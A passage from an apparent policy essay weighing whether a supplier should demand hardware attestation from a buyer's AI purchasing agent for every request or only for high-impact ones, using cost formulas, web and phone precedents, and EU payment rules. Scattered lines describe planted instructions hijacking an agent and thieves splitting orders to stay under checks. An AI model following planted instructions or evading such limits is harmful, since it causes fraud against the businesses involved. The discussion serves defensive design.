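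Remedies after a leak don't help much either. A supplier can recover a wrongly shipped motor or stop a refund, but it can't take back prices a competitor has already seen. It could sue for damages if it discovered the leak and could prove who was responsible.

The supplier should first consider whether it needs to send the list. It could answer individual price queries and limit their number, which would expose much less. If the agent needs the whole list, for example to compare thousands of combinations of parts, only attestation can give the supplier, before sending the list, technical evidence of how the receiving software will treat it. The supplier would encrypt the list so that only a key inside the attested TEE could decrypt it.

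The physical attacks on TEEs still apply, and a planted instruction might persuade the approved agent to reveal some prices. If disclosure would be ruinous, the supplier should not share the list.

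## Arguments for requiring it only for high-impact actions, and against

Attestation is easiest to justify for the confidential price list and hardest to justify for a query about one part. For everything in between, the supplier can ask three questions, similar to those that courts in many countries ask when a government restricts a right:

- Does the demand reduce the risk from this request?
- Would something less burdensome reduce it just as well?
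- Does what the demand protects justify the burden?

| Request | Reduces the risk? | Something less burdensome? | Burden justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price query | Hardly, because there is little risk | A limit on the number of queries | No |
| Order for 10 motors | Yes, against altered software or a stolen credential | Registered addresses and a weekly cap | No |
| Order for 500 motors | Yes, against the same attacks | Approval by a named employee, if one is available | Probably, if the agent has to order unattended |
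| Change of bank details | Yes, against the same attacks | A call-back, which would probably stop more fraud | Only as an addition to the call-back |
| Whole confidential price list | Yes | Single prices, if they are enough for the buyer | Yes, unless a leak would be ruinous |

A high-impact action is one that could cause a large or irreversible loss if it went wrong. The last three requests in the table all qualify, but the case for attestation differs for each. It is weakest for the bank details, even though a mistake there could cost the most money, because a phone call is a better check. High impact is therefore a reason to consider attestation, but not enough on its own to justify requiring it.

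Whether attestation reduces the risk depends on what the evidence covers. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent in a TEE "can still silently acquire tools". Proof of the harness code alone therefore doesn't help a supplier that is worried about the agent acquiring a new tool.

### Most requests are harmless

At the rates used earlier, one buyer's agent sends about 730,000 price queries, 7,300 orders and two changes of bank details a year. If the supplier required attestation for every request, 99% of the checks would be on price queries.

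*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly proposes a "complexity floor" for all the checks and contracts involved in handing work to an agent. Tasks with "low criticality, high certainty, and short duration" would skip the checks, whose overhead could otherwise exceed the value of the task.

They also want stricter controls on actions that nobody can reverse, such as trading shares, deleting a database and sending an external email. But irreversibility is a poor test by itself, because an action like sending an email can do little harm even though it is permanent. The supplier can't take back a price it has quoted either, but it loses almost nothing if the query was bogus, and it should ignore permanent losses that small.

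The measured delay per query can be very small. The TEE itself, the upkeep and the false refusals are more serious burdens, and a universal requirement would impose them on every buyer.

### Refusals and exceptions

False refusals can also make people less careful with real ones. With 200 customers and one false refusal per 1,000 checks, a supplier that attests every order would wrongly refuse about 1,460 orders a year. If two thieves a year also failed the check, the employee who handles refused orders would find one fraud in about 730 refusals, and would probably soon start granting exceptions without looking. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who get too many approval requests may start approving by habit.

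If the supplier checked only changes of bank details, it would wrongly refuse about two of them every five years. With two real attacks a year, five out of six refusals would be of real attacks, and the employee would have good reason to investigate each one.

A supporter of universal attestation could reply that the companies should make fewer errors. That would help, but even at one false refusal per 100,000 checks, the supplier would wrongly refuse about 15 orders a year, and only about one refusal in eight would involve a fraud.

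### Buyers who can't produce the evidence

Some careful buyers would fail an attestation requirement because their providers don't supply the evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers TEE-protected model calls through its API, although both companies rent out machines with TEEs. A supplier that insisted on evidence about the model would exclude every buyer whose agent depends on these services. If the supplier asked only for evidence about the harness, most of these buyers could comply by moving the harness to a protected machine.

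Web Environment Integrity (WEI), a proposal for web browsers, ran into the same problem in 2023. It would have let a website request a signed token from a visitor's browser attesting to the device and its software. Google's *Intent to Prototype* presented WEI as a lasting defence against abuse "while still protecting users' privacy". Websites could have used it to check that people, not bots, were viewing their advertisements, or that players in an online game weren't cheating.

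Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, examines how much the token would have to cover:

1. If it shows only that a trusted manufacturer made the device, an attacker can buy one device and produce tokens for any number of browsers running elsewhere.
2. If it also limits the number of tokens per device, the attacker has to buy more devices. But a cheating player needs only one.
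3. If it identifies the browser, a website can reject software that allows cheating. The website then needs a list of approved browsers, and probably approved operating systems and extensions too. Anyone who builds their own browser is locked out.

Requiring more useful evidence excludes more honest people, and this also applies to purchasing agents. Requiring proof of a genuine TEE excludes few buyers but achieves little, while requiring a well-known vendor's harness would exclude a buyer that wrote its own. Two companies with a contract can solve this by adding the buyer's harness to the list of accepted harnesses, but a website can't negotiate with every visitor.

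*WEI?*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, concedes that WEI might have reduced some fraud. It compares the proposal to a shop that handcuffs every customer to prevent shoplifting, which would work but would burden customers with the shop's own problem. The objection is to who carries the burden, so it would still apply if attestation were quick and reliable.

Google considered having Chrome withhold the token on a small percentage of computers to discourage websites from excluding visitors who lacked one. Websites that turned away visitors without a token would then also lose some ordinary Chrome users. EFF replied that many websites would accept the loss. It also noted that Google sells advertising and would profit from keeping the percentage low.

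Google dropped Web Environment Integrity (WEI) in November 2023 (9to5Google, *Chrome not proceeding with Web Integrity API*). Apple had already released its own scheme, Private Access Tokens. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes the journalist Thomas Claburn, who considered Apple's scheme arguably less worrying because far fewer people use Apple's browser. By the same reasoning, an attestation requirement can do much less harm if it comes from one supplier with 200 customers than if it comes from a marketplace that most manufacturers have to use.

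The comparison with the web has limits. EFF does not want attestation banned and thinks it may be appropriate in some distributed systems, such as voting machines that a vendor has to check in the field. It objects to attestation on "open platforms", where anyone can take part without permission. The purchasing agent works under a standing agreement between two companies, and no private person's computer is involved. But a small workshop that depends on one dominant supplier may have as little choice about attestation as someone visiting a website.

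Educated Guesswork also describes an older dispute that suggests a less exclusive rule. Until 1968, US telephone customers generally couldn't connect equipment that the phone company hadn't supplied. Regulators then allowed any device that didn't harm the network, and inventors soon produced cordless phones, answering machines and modems. The supplier could likewise judge requests by their effects and let buyers choose their own software. This works only if the supplier's defences are sound. The phone network had relied on all its parts being trustworthy, and people exploited this to make free calls.

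### Who decides which software is acceptable

Requiring attestation gives power to whoever keeps the list of acceptable software. This is already a problem on Android, where many banking apps use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone is genuine and runs certified software. Google can't give "any security, privacy, or app compatibility assurances" for uncertified devices, according to Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*.

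GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security, fails many of these checks. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) reports the project's complaint that Google's Play Integrity bans it "despite it being far more secure than anything they permit". GrapheneOS also criticised Apple's similar system. Neither Google nor Apple had replied publicly by 10 May.

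GrapheneOS has an obvious interest in this dispute, and the claim that its system is more secure comes from GrapheneOS itself, but its narrower complaint is harder to dismiss. Its *Attestation compatibility guide* says that Google rejects GrapheneOS because it doesn't license Google's apps, while some cheap phones with broken attestation hardware still pass. If this is right, the certificate partly reflects a business relationship, and a bank that relies on it unintentionally enforces that relationship. A supplier could make the same mistake by accepting only harnesses from vendors that paid to join a certification scheme.

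The guide also offers a remedy, which is for an app's developer to check the phone's hardware evidence directly and keep its own list of acceptable operating systems. The developer then needs Google only for the list of revoked keys. The supplier can likewise run its own verifier, so that it relies on the chip maker to vouch for the chip but not for the harness. The supplier then has to do the upkeep itself.

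Sharing an open verifier would spread that work. heise online's *Paying without Google* reports that a group led by the German phone maker Volla is planning Unified Attestation, an open-source alternative to Play Integrity. Several organisations would run the checking service, anyone could use the test suite, and the members would certify each other's phones and operating systems.

PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS also rejected the scheme, arguing that companies that sell phones shouldn't decide which operating systems may run apps. The objection seems fair, because members could be lenient with each other and strict with outsiders even if the code is open. For the supplier, open code probably matters less than whether the acceptance rules are public, buyers can choose between verifiers,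 and a rejected buyer can appeal to someone who isn't a competitor.

None of these remedies removes the chip makers' control over the keys in their own processors, but the supplier can reduce its dependence on any one maker by accepting processors from several.

### What the evidence reveals

A supplier can learn a lot about a buyer from raw evidence. Every kind of hardware that Voit and colleagues list might reveal the chip's maker, the particular hardware and its firmware, and TEEs might also reveal the software build. From a year of this evidence, a supplier could work out how quickly each buyer installs security patches, how many servers it uses and perhaps who supplies its harness. A thief who stole these records would know which buyers to attack first.

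The agent's settings may be more sensitive than its software. If the buyer proves that its agent won't pay more than $320 for a motor, and the supplier knows which settings produce the approved hash, the supplier has little reason to quote less than $320. EFF raised a related concern about Web Environment Integrity (WEI). Some sites use details of a visitor's device to decide whether to charge more. A browser can currently send a plausible false description, but under WEI it couldn't.

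There are several ways to reveal less:

- An independent verifier can examine the evidence and give the supplier only its judgement. The verifier still learns everything.
- With selective disclosure, which *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes for agents' certificates, the buyer shows only some fields of a signed certificate and proves that they come from the original.
- Direct anonymous attestation, which the TPM standard has long included, lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is.

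Anonymous attestation hides which processor signed an order, so the supplier can't check that it was one of the buyer's listed processors. This removes one of the best defences against forged evidence, because a thief with a key from any chip in the group could pass as a genuine member until someone discovered the theft and revoked the key. The method can still let a supplier recognise repeated signatures from the same chip and limit requests per machine, without letting two suppliers compare their records to follow one buyer.

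Anonymity is of little use to the purchasing agent because the supplier already knows the buyer. Anonymity would be more useful to a consumer's agent that compares prices at shops it has never dealt with. The manufacturer has more reason to hide its settings, so an independent verifier suits it better.

A buyer may also want to conceal the other companies it uses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each company in a chain check the next one and pass on a signed summary. The buyer could then vouch for its currency-conversion tool without naming the company that runs it. But the supplier would again rely on the buyer's word, so Tomašev and colleagues add that a third party should certify how the buyer does its checks.

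### The case for attesting everything

The most explicit advocate of evidence for every action is OPAQUE, a company that sells it. When OPAQUE announced version 3.0 of its platform in June, it promised that "every AI action" would run under hardware-enforced rules and produce a signed receipt (OPAQUE, 2026). The announcement included supportive statements from managers at AMD and Nvidia, which make the necessary chips. Madhu Rangarajan of AMD said that trust must rest on "verifiable evidence, not assumptions", but neither manager said that every action needs such evidence.

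A receipt for every action is also a milder requirement than refusing every request without attestation. The supplier could store receipts for use in disputes without ever delaying a price query. Still, some arguments for universal attestation are serious regardless of who makes them.

One argument against requiring attestation only for high-impact actions is that a thief can do large harm through small permitted steps. Tomašev and colleagues warn that attackers can split an illicit goal "into seemingly benign components". If the supplier requires attestation only for orders above $10,000, a thief can place twenty $3,000 orders of ten motors each and take $60,000 worth of motors without triggering the check. Similarly, an agent making 2,000 price queries a day could copy a 10,000-part price list in five days.

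This is a good argument against judging each action separately, but it gives weaker support for attesting each one. If a planted instruction misleads an unmodified agent, all twenty orders will still carry valid attestation evidence. Attestation would catch the thief only if he had altered the agent's software or sent the orders from his own machine.

The supplier would do better to keep a running total. If any order that takes the week's total above $10,000 triggers the stronger check, the thief's first three orders go through and the fourth is held. But the supplier can't look for patterns across many agents, as Li and colleagues do within one cluster, because it sees only its own orders. If a thief sent one order to each of twenty suppliers, attesting those orders wouldn't reveal the pattern to any of them.

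Another argument against requiring attestation only for high-impact actions is that people can't always tell beforehand which actions those are. Changing the finance manager's phone number looks trivial, but a thief who does it can answer the call-back that protects the bank details. Salfeld-Nebgen calls the choice of high-risk actions "an organisational judgement", and organisations will sometimes judge badly. The supplier can reduce this risk by treating every new type of request as high-impact until someone has reviewed it, and by asking what each request would make possible.

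Advocates also say that agents act too fast for anyone to classify their actions. This seems mostly wrong for an ordinary ordering system, which accepts perhaps 30 types of request. Two employees could classify those in an afternoon, and software could then apply their classifications as requests arrive. The objection is stronger if the supplier has its own agent that accepts requests in free text, since a single sentence can ask for almost anything. In that case, the supplier should classify the actions its agent can take.

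The best argument for frequent attestation is early detection. Suppose an intruder alters the buyer's harness in March and waits until June to place a large order. If the supplier checks only large orders, the intruder can study prices and stock levels for three months. A regular check could expose the change in March if it measures the part that was altered. The buyer benefits most from early detection and can run the check on its own servers without the supplier, but the supplier can't tell whether it does.

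Frequent use also keeps the check working. If a buyer proves what software it is running only twice a year, an expired certificate or a missing reference value may go unnoticed until the buyer needs to change its bank details. A monthly test with a harmless request would find most of these faults with very little effort.

Finally, once the system exists, exchanging evidence for each extra attestation takes fewer resources, but this doesn't reduce the upkeep or the harm from false refusals.

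### What others recommend

Most published advice on agents recommends stronger checks for riskier work, but it rarely connects attestation itself with high impact.

Tomašev and colleagues come close to proposing attestation only for high-impact actions. They would grant standing permissions for routine tasks with "low criticality and high reversibility", based on facts such as an agent's membership of an organisation or its safety certificates. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, agents would receive access "on a just-in-time basis", sometimes with a person's approval. However, when they discuss attestation, they say that whoever assigns the task can attest the agent's code "before provisioning it with sensitive data". That supports attestation for the price list more directly than for the order of 500 motors.

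They also think competition will push companies to skip expensive checks, so they want "safety floors", mandatory checks on some types of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data. They worry that strong checks could become "a luxury good", leaving poorer users with unverified agents. Both points suggest that a supplier should set its requirements by the type of action, not by how much a customer pays.

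The Coalition for Secure AI considers the agent's capability as well as its impact, according to Attribit ID's *Security leaders*, which describes the coalition's grid of recommended controls:

| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | Environment attestation and just-in-time credentials | Full identity management, with short-lived identities and continuous evaluation |
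| **Low capability** | Narrow service accounts and basic key rotation | Short-lived tokens and detection of unusual behaviour |

The grid lists attestation by name only in its low-impact column. This makes some sense because a capable agent may find ways to do more than its permissions suggest. The controls for the riskiest agents may include attestation without naming it. Either way, the grid doesn't support a rule based on impact alone.

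OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance, is less specific. Its *General controls* says organisations should document "oversight tiers" and "prohibited autonomous actions". A supplier could require attestation for one of its tiers, but would have to decide which actions belong there.

NIST hasn't settled whether attestation should be required only for high-impact actions. Its draft concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, builds on existing identity and access standards such as OAuth, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in June 2026. A concept paper imposes no requirements, so the supplier can't cite it as a rule for or against attestation.

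The IETF draft by Voit and colleagues quotes a 2021 US presidential order, which says that trust "should be proportional to how trustworthy and transparent that infrastructure is". Under this principle, how much a supplier trusts a buyer depends on the buyer's evidence, while a rule about high-impact actions makes the evidence required depend on the stakes. A supplier can do both. If a buyer's evidence is weak, the supplier can limit the rate of its requests instead of refusing them all, an option the draft mentions.

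Other proposals reserve different, more demanding checks for important actions. Auth0, which sells login services, recommends a step-up, in which an agent's request for a "high-risk" permission triggers a new login check or a request for a person's consent. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* suggests mathematical proofs of an agent's computation for cases such as "financial settlement", where a delay of about 120 seconds may be acceptable. That estimate seems too low for a large model, because such proofs have been slow even for tiny networks.

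### Attesting sessions, with fresh evidence for large actions

A middle position combines the two approaches. The buyer's agent attests at the start of each session, perhaps every hour, and the supplier accepts price queries and small orders on that basis. For a high-impact action, the supplier requires fresh evidence bound to that request. The bundle in Voit and colleagues' draft would provide much of this evidence, but the supplier would have to request a full attestation to get new measurements.

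This keeps the delay small and offers a good chance of early detection. But if every session requires attestation, a buyer without a TEE can't even ask for a price, so the rule excludes as many buyers as requiring attestation for every action. The supplier also has to keep its reference values current all year.

Making session attestation optional would be better. Buyers that attest would get higher limits, and the others could still send price queries and place small orders. This resembles the "graduated authority" that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which less trusted agents face lower transaction limits and more oversight. The table compares the two versions.

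| Objection | Every session must attest | Session attestation is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests take longer | Mostly met | Mostly met |
| False refusals stop routine work | Partly met, since one failure can block an hour's queries | Met, because a failure only lowers the limits |
| Buyers without TEEs lose access | Not met | Met for small requests |
| Evidence reveals too much | Partly met, with an independent verifier | Met for buyers that choose not to attest |
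| Chip makers and verifiers gain control | Not met | Partly met, since small buyers can do without them |
| Small steps add up to a large harm | Only with running totals | Only with running totals |
| The supplier misjudges an action's impact | Partly met | Partly met for buyers that attest |
| The supplier discovers an altered agent too late | Mostly met | Mostly met for buyers that attest |

For high-impact actions, the supplier should also offer an alternative to attestation when one works equally well. A buyer without a TEE could have a named employee approve the order for 500 motors. No alternative works as well for the confidential price list, so that buyer could get only single prices.

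Making attestation optional leaves the supplier more exposed, because a thief will pose as a buyer that doesn't attest. The supplier therefore has to set those limits so that it can afford the loss. It should also record which buyers normally attest, and phone any that stop.

An optional check can become compulsory in practice if the limits without it are too low to be useful. Google planned to withhold WEI tokens from some computers to prevent this on the web. The supplier can notice the problem more easily, by counting how often honest buyers without attestation reach their limits in an ordinary month, and can raise the limits if many do.

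## Setting the threshold and putting the rule in force

A supplier that requires fresh attestation only for large actions has to decide how large, and its ordering system has to apply the answer to every request. The work takes seven steps:

1. List every type of request that the ordering system accepts, including minor ones such as a new phone number for the finance manager.
2. Estimate how much a fraudulent request of each type would cost, and how much of that the supplier could recover.
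3. Subtract the fraud that existing checks already stop, such as registered addresses and call-backs.
4. Compare what remains with the cost of attestation.
5. Assign each type of request to a tier.
6. Write the rule precisely enough for ordinary software to apply it.
7. Test the rule on real traffic before it refuses anything, and send it some requests that it ought to refuse.

The supplier can do most of this alone. But Reid and colleagues point out that the available controls, and who can put them in place, depend on the governance the two sides share. Only the buyer can move its harness into a TEE, but the supplier can change a threshold at any time, so the rule should be in their contract, with a notice period for changes.

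### The break-even loss

Attestation is worth its cost for a particular request when

$$p \times r \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the request comes from altered agent software, and *r* is the share of those cases that attestation alone would stop. *L* is the loss the supplier wouldn't recover, and *c* is the cost of one attestation, including delays and false refusals. A thief's own program counts as altered software if it poses as the buyer's agent.

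The value of *r* depends on what the other checks already stop. Suppose that altered software sends 100 fraudulent orders. Existing checks stop 40 of them, and attestation would stop 50 of the remaining 60, so *r* is 50/100, or 0.5. Attestation would miss the last ten because the thief has forged the evidence or changed something that the evidence doesn't cover.

If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *c* is 2 cents, the threshold is

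$$L = \frac{c}{p \times r} = \frac{0.02}{0.00001 \times 0.5} = 4{,}000$$

For a $500 order, attestation saves a quarter of a cent on average, so it isn't worth 2 cents. For a $20,000 order it saves 10 cents, so it is. But all these inputs are assumptions, and the threshold moves a long way when they change:

| *p* | *c* | Threshold with *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.02 | $40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.001 | $200 |
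| 1 in 100,000 | $0.02 | $4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.045 | $9,000 |
| 1 in 730,000 | $0.02 | $29,200 |

A check can easily cost 4.5 cents. If the supplier wrongly refuses 1 order in 1,000 and settles each case with a $25 phone call, the calls alone add 2.5 cents per check. The rate of 1 in 730,000 equals two altered requests a year among the 1.46 million orders that 200 customers send.

An order can pass this test even though the system as a whole loses money. Attestation saves a net 8 cents on each $20,000 order, so a supplier that receives five a day would save about $146 a year. That is far less than the cost of building the system, and even the lowest upkeep estimated earlier, for 200 customers on a shared gateway product, was $40,000 a year. Attestation saves $10,000 on average for each $20,000 order that comes from altered software, so about four of the 1,825 large orders each year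 would have to come from altered software to cover that upkeep. A supplier that expects fewer should ask a named employee to approve large orders instead.

A change of bank details could cost perhaps $50,000, but the call-back already stops most fraud, so *r* is at most about 0.1. Attestation then saves 5 cents per change at the first value of *p*. If each change needs its own $200 review of the buyer's software, attestation would make sense only if more than 1 change in 25 came from altered software. If the supplier already keeps current reference values for large orders, the extra check costs about 2 cents and is worth adding.

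Hardly any other check protects the confidential price list, so there is little to subtract. If *r* is 0.9 and a leak would cost $200,000, attestation saves $1.80 each time the supplier sends the list.

The formula treats one loss of $2 million the same as a thousand losses of $2,000, although the single loss might bankrupt the supplier. No agent should be able to cause a loss that large, whatever evidence it presents. Because the buyer pays for the TEE, the supplier will also be tempted to leave the buyer's share out of *c*, which would set the threshold too low.

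### How poorly anyone knows *p*

There seem to be no published figures on how often altered agent software sends requests to other companies, and the supplier can't easily measure the rate itself. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 orders in a row with none from altered software, assuming the cases are independent. That would take 75 days at 4,000 orders a day, but 164 years at five large orders a day.

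The cases aren't independent, because one intruder may send fifty orders in a night. The supplier may also take months to learn that an order was fraudulent, and may never learn whether the cause was altered software or a forged email.

An average over all orders is also misleading, because thieves prefer large ones. If 1 in 100,000 orders is altered, the supplier's 1.46 million orders a year would include about 15 altered ones. If 1% of orders are large but half of the altered ones are, then *p* for a large order is about 1 in 2,000. Attestation would then save about $73,000 a year on large orders of $20,000 each, which covers the $40,000 upkeep.

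It is probably easier to work backwards from the break-even rate. For a $20,000 order, a 2-cent check breaks even when *p* is 1 in 500,000. The supplier can judge whether the true rate is likely to be higher than that without knowing what it is. To justify the whole system, it has to find four altered orders a year plausible, which is much harder if it has never seen one.

The threshold also affects *p*. Buyers have to know about a $4,000 limit to prepare for it, so a thief can find out too and place $3,900 orders. To make this riskier, the supplier could demand attestation for a random 5% of smaller orders from buyers that already have a TEE. A thief who placed ten such orders would then have a 40% chance of facing at least one check.

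### Small orders that add up

Fifty $400 orders cost the supplier as much as one $20,000 order, but each is far below the threshold, so the running total needs its own limit.

European payment law already combines the two kinds of limit. Banks and other payment companies must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires the payer to prove their identity with at least two of the following: something they know, something they have and something they are. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment company skip this for an online payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier exempt payments total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments.

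The count restarts when the payer authenticates, not at the end of the week, and the supplier should likewise reset its total only after a successful attestation. If a $4,000 allowance reset every week, a thief who took all of it each time could take $208,000 in a year. Under the attestation rule, he could take only $4,000 before having to pass the check.

In the fifty-order example, the 11th order takes the total to $4,400 and triggers a check. If the agent passes each time, the supplier checks only the 11th, 22nd, 33rd and 44th orders. This costs 8 cents, compared with $1 for attesting all fifty. The supplier can also take an order off the total once the buyer has paid for it.

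The European rule's €100 limit covers only previous payments, so a payer who has already reached it can apparently make one more payment of up to €30. The supplier should count the current order towards its own limit. In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a query to the European Banking Authority, a bank asked whether the limits apply to the whole account or separately to each authorised user. The supplier should give each buyer a single allowance, because a buyer with ten agents would otherwise have ten, and so would anyone who broke into the buyer's systems.

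Other parts of the regulation would suit agents too:

- Adding a payee to a list of trusted payees requires strong authentication, but paying someone on the list doesn't. A new delivery address should likewise need a stronger check than an order to an address already on file.
- The payer can approve a batch of payments with one code, which is valid only for that total and those payees. The buyer could attest fifty orders together by having the hardware sign one hash of the whole batch.
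- Payment companies can exempt some larger payments if their measured fraud rate for that type of payment is low enough and a real-time check finds nothing unusual. An auditor has to examine the method and the fraud rates every year.

The last exemption is based on measured fraud instead of a guess. The supplier can't yet make a similar measurement for altered software, but it could at least wait for a year of low losses before raising its threshold.

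The euro amounts don't transfer, because regulators chose them for payments that a person has to stop and approve. They may also change, because the EU is replacing the underlying law. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors approved the new package on 22 April. Zammit and Savona of WH Partners write that the text keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemptions for low amounts, trusted payees and low-risk payments. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* advises firms to expect the new regime by late 2027, with detailed technical standards to follow.

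### Assurance levels for people

The US government has a more general procedure for matching the strength of checks to the stakes. NIST released the fourth revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025 (NIST, 2025). Under NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, an organisation describes its online service and, for each group of users, rates the harm an impostor could do as low, moderate or high. It then picks a matching assurance level from 1 to 3, adjusts it, and monitors the results.

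The levels don't transfer to agents. They describe how well an organisation has verified a person, and NIST notes that the guidelines don't explicitly address authentication between machines or access to programming interfaces on someone's behalf. The examples are still useful. They set the middle level of identity checking for users who can change where their pay goes, and the highest for access to large sets of sensitive data. Similarly, the case for attestation was stronger for the price list than for the bank details.

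The adjustment step is worth copying in full. After choosing a level, the organisation must assess the harm the check itself might do, for example to honest users who can't pass it. It can substitute another control, but it must write down the reason, how well the substitute compares and what risk remains. It must also record any change it made to save money. A supplier that followed this procedure would have to record a reason such as "we accept a named employee's approval because 40 of our buyers have no TEE", and a later reviewer could check whether that was still true.

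NIST also lets organisations split a service so people can use the less sensitive parts at a lower level. The supplier needs this split because the same agent sends both price queries and large orders.

### Frequent and rare checks on phones

Google's Play Integrity, the service that many banking apps use to check phones, is a closer precedent because it actually performs attestation. It offers two kinds of request, which Android Developers' *Make a classic API request* compares:

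| | Standard request | Classic request |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Any action, on demand | Occasional checks of the most valuable or sensitive actions |
| Typical delay | A few hundred milliseconds, after a warm-up of a few seconds | A few seconds |
| Freshness | Some automatic caching | Google recomputes everything each time |
| Protection against reuse | Google handles it | The app's developer handles it, with a nonce |
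| Limit per copy of the app | No public limit | Five a minute |

The warm-up stores part of the attestation on the phone, so there is less to do when the user acts (Android Developers' *Make a standard API request*). This resembles a session in which the buyer's agent attests once and then sends many price queries.

Either kind of request can carry a hash of the action, so the lighter check also protects the action's contents. For classic requests, Google recommends hashing the action together with a unique value from the app's server, nearly the same method described earlier for the order of 500 motors. It also advises against storing a classic result for later use, because an attacker could copy it to another device.

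Developers can separately choose how strong the evidence has to be. According to the Android Developers Blog (2024), the strongest verdict on newer phones requires a security update from the past year, and Google suggests requiring that verdict for sensitive features such as transfers. The supplier likewise has to choose how fresh the result must be and how recent the harness must be.

Each app can make 10,000 requests a day unless Google agrees to more. The supplier's 4,000 daily orders would fit within such a limit, but its 400,000 price queries wouldn't. A provider of attestation for agents might impose a similar limit, in which case the supplier couldn't attest every request.

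### The supplier's rule

With these borrowings, the supplier's rule might look like this:

| Request | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Price query | A signed request and a limit on the number of queries |
| Order that leaves the running total at $4,000 or less | A signed request and a registered delivery address |
| Order that takes the running total above $4,000 | The same, plus fresh attestation bound to the order or approval by a named employee |
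| Change of bank or contact details | A call-back and a waiting period, plus attestation if the buyer already attests its orders |
| Whole price list | Fresh attestation, with no substitute |
| Any new type of request | A call-back, until someone has classified it |

A single order above $4,000 takes the total above $4,000, so one threshold covers both large orders and split ones. A named employee's approval resets the total just as attestation does.

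### Checking at the moment of action

A rule like this can fail between the decision and the action. The agent might change the order after the supplier approves it, or send the same approval twice. In *From Intent to Execution Grant* (September 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese security company Chengdu Havenlon propose a set of requirements for this last step, called EBL-Core. It covers high-risk actions by AI agents, such as transferring money, deploying software and disclosing data.

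For a $20,000 order, the process would run as follows:

1. The buyer's authorisation becomes a structured record, for example "motors for up to $25,000, to a registered address".
2. The agent submits one complete order, with every important detail fixed.
3. A program compares the order with the authorisation, the supplier's policies, the required evidence and the time.
4. If everything passes, the program produces a record of the decision. The record identifies the exact order, the policy versions and the evidence, and states how long the decision remains valid.
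5. A separate step issues a permission that works once, for that order only.
6. When the supplier's system is about to accept the order, it repeats the checks and uses up the permission in the same indivisible step.

At step 6, the system refuses if anyone has changed the order or the policies, if any evidence has expired, or if someone has already used or withdrawn the permission. The required evidence can include an attestation result. The profile classifies evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence counts.

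The profile also divides the rules into two layers. A root policy sets conditions that nobody can relax in daily operation, and an operational policy can only add further conditions. The supplier could put the $4,000 threshold in the root policy. Its fraud team could then lower the threshold to $2,000 during a wave of attacks, but a sales manager couldn't raise it to $50,000 for a favoured customer.

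Wu and colleagues built a small demonstration for money transfers. It gave the expected answer in all 34 test decisions and in 15 further tests of permissions, including altered or withdrawn ones. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests using the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. These results show that the rules are consistent enough to program. They are weak evidence of security in practice, because the same team wrote the software and the tests, and everything ran in one computer's memory.

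The profile leaves several problems for the supplier to solve. It doesn't establish that the evidence is true or that the authorisation reflects what the buyer wanted. It also protects only requests that pass through the checking point. If an employee can enter an order by hand on another screen, a thief will try to steal that employee's password to avoid the check.

The indivisible step is easy to carry out in a database but impossible with a truck, so the supplier can treat the release of the order to the warehouse as the protected action. If the supplier also wants new evidence before the truck leaves, that requires a new decision, because the profile doesn't allow anyone to add evidence to an earlier decision.

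### Refusals and outages

When the verifier is down, the attestation result is missing, so the profile requires a refusal. For the supplier, this should mean holding the order and retrying at increasing intervals, as Google recommends for classic requests. A person can approve the order in the meantime.

Such outages can be rare. Google says the server that decodes Play Integrity results is available 99.9% of the time, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. With an equally reliable verifier and five large orders a day, the supplier would hold about two of them a year.

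Attestation can also depend on fewer outside services. Classic requests let an app's own server check the result without contacting Google. Guidelines from the German interior ministry (BMI) require this for the country's digital identity wallet. The stated reason is privacy, but checking the result this way also leaves one less service that can fail.

The buyer may offer a smaller order while it waits. Wu and colleagues would treat this as a new request that must pass on its own merits. That is sensible as long as the running total still applies, because a thief who disables the verifier can then gain at most $4,000.

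Giving the reason for a refusal helps an honest buyer fix the fault, but it also helps an intruder learn what the supplier will accept. The European payment rules forbid revealing which part of a failed authentication was wrong, and require a block after at most five failures in a row. The supplier could tell the agent only that it was refused, and send the details to the buyer's security contact.

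### Emergency exceptions

Suppose a buyer's production line stops at night and the buyer needs a $20,000 part at once, but its agent fails attestation because a software update that evening changed the harness's hash. The supplier should be able to make an exception, but it should use another check in place of attestation.

The supplier could write these conditions into its root policy in advance:

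- A person at the buyer asks for the exception, since a hijacked agent can describe any order as urgent. The thief's document in the motors example did just that.
- An employee calls back on the number in the contract and reads out the part, the price and the delivery address.
- Two employees at the supplier approve it, and neither works on commission.
- The exception covers one order and expires the same day.
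- Someone who didn't approve it reviews it within a week.

The price list should have no such exception, because a phone call can't show what the buyer's software will do with it.

### Signs that the threshold is wrong

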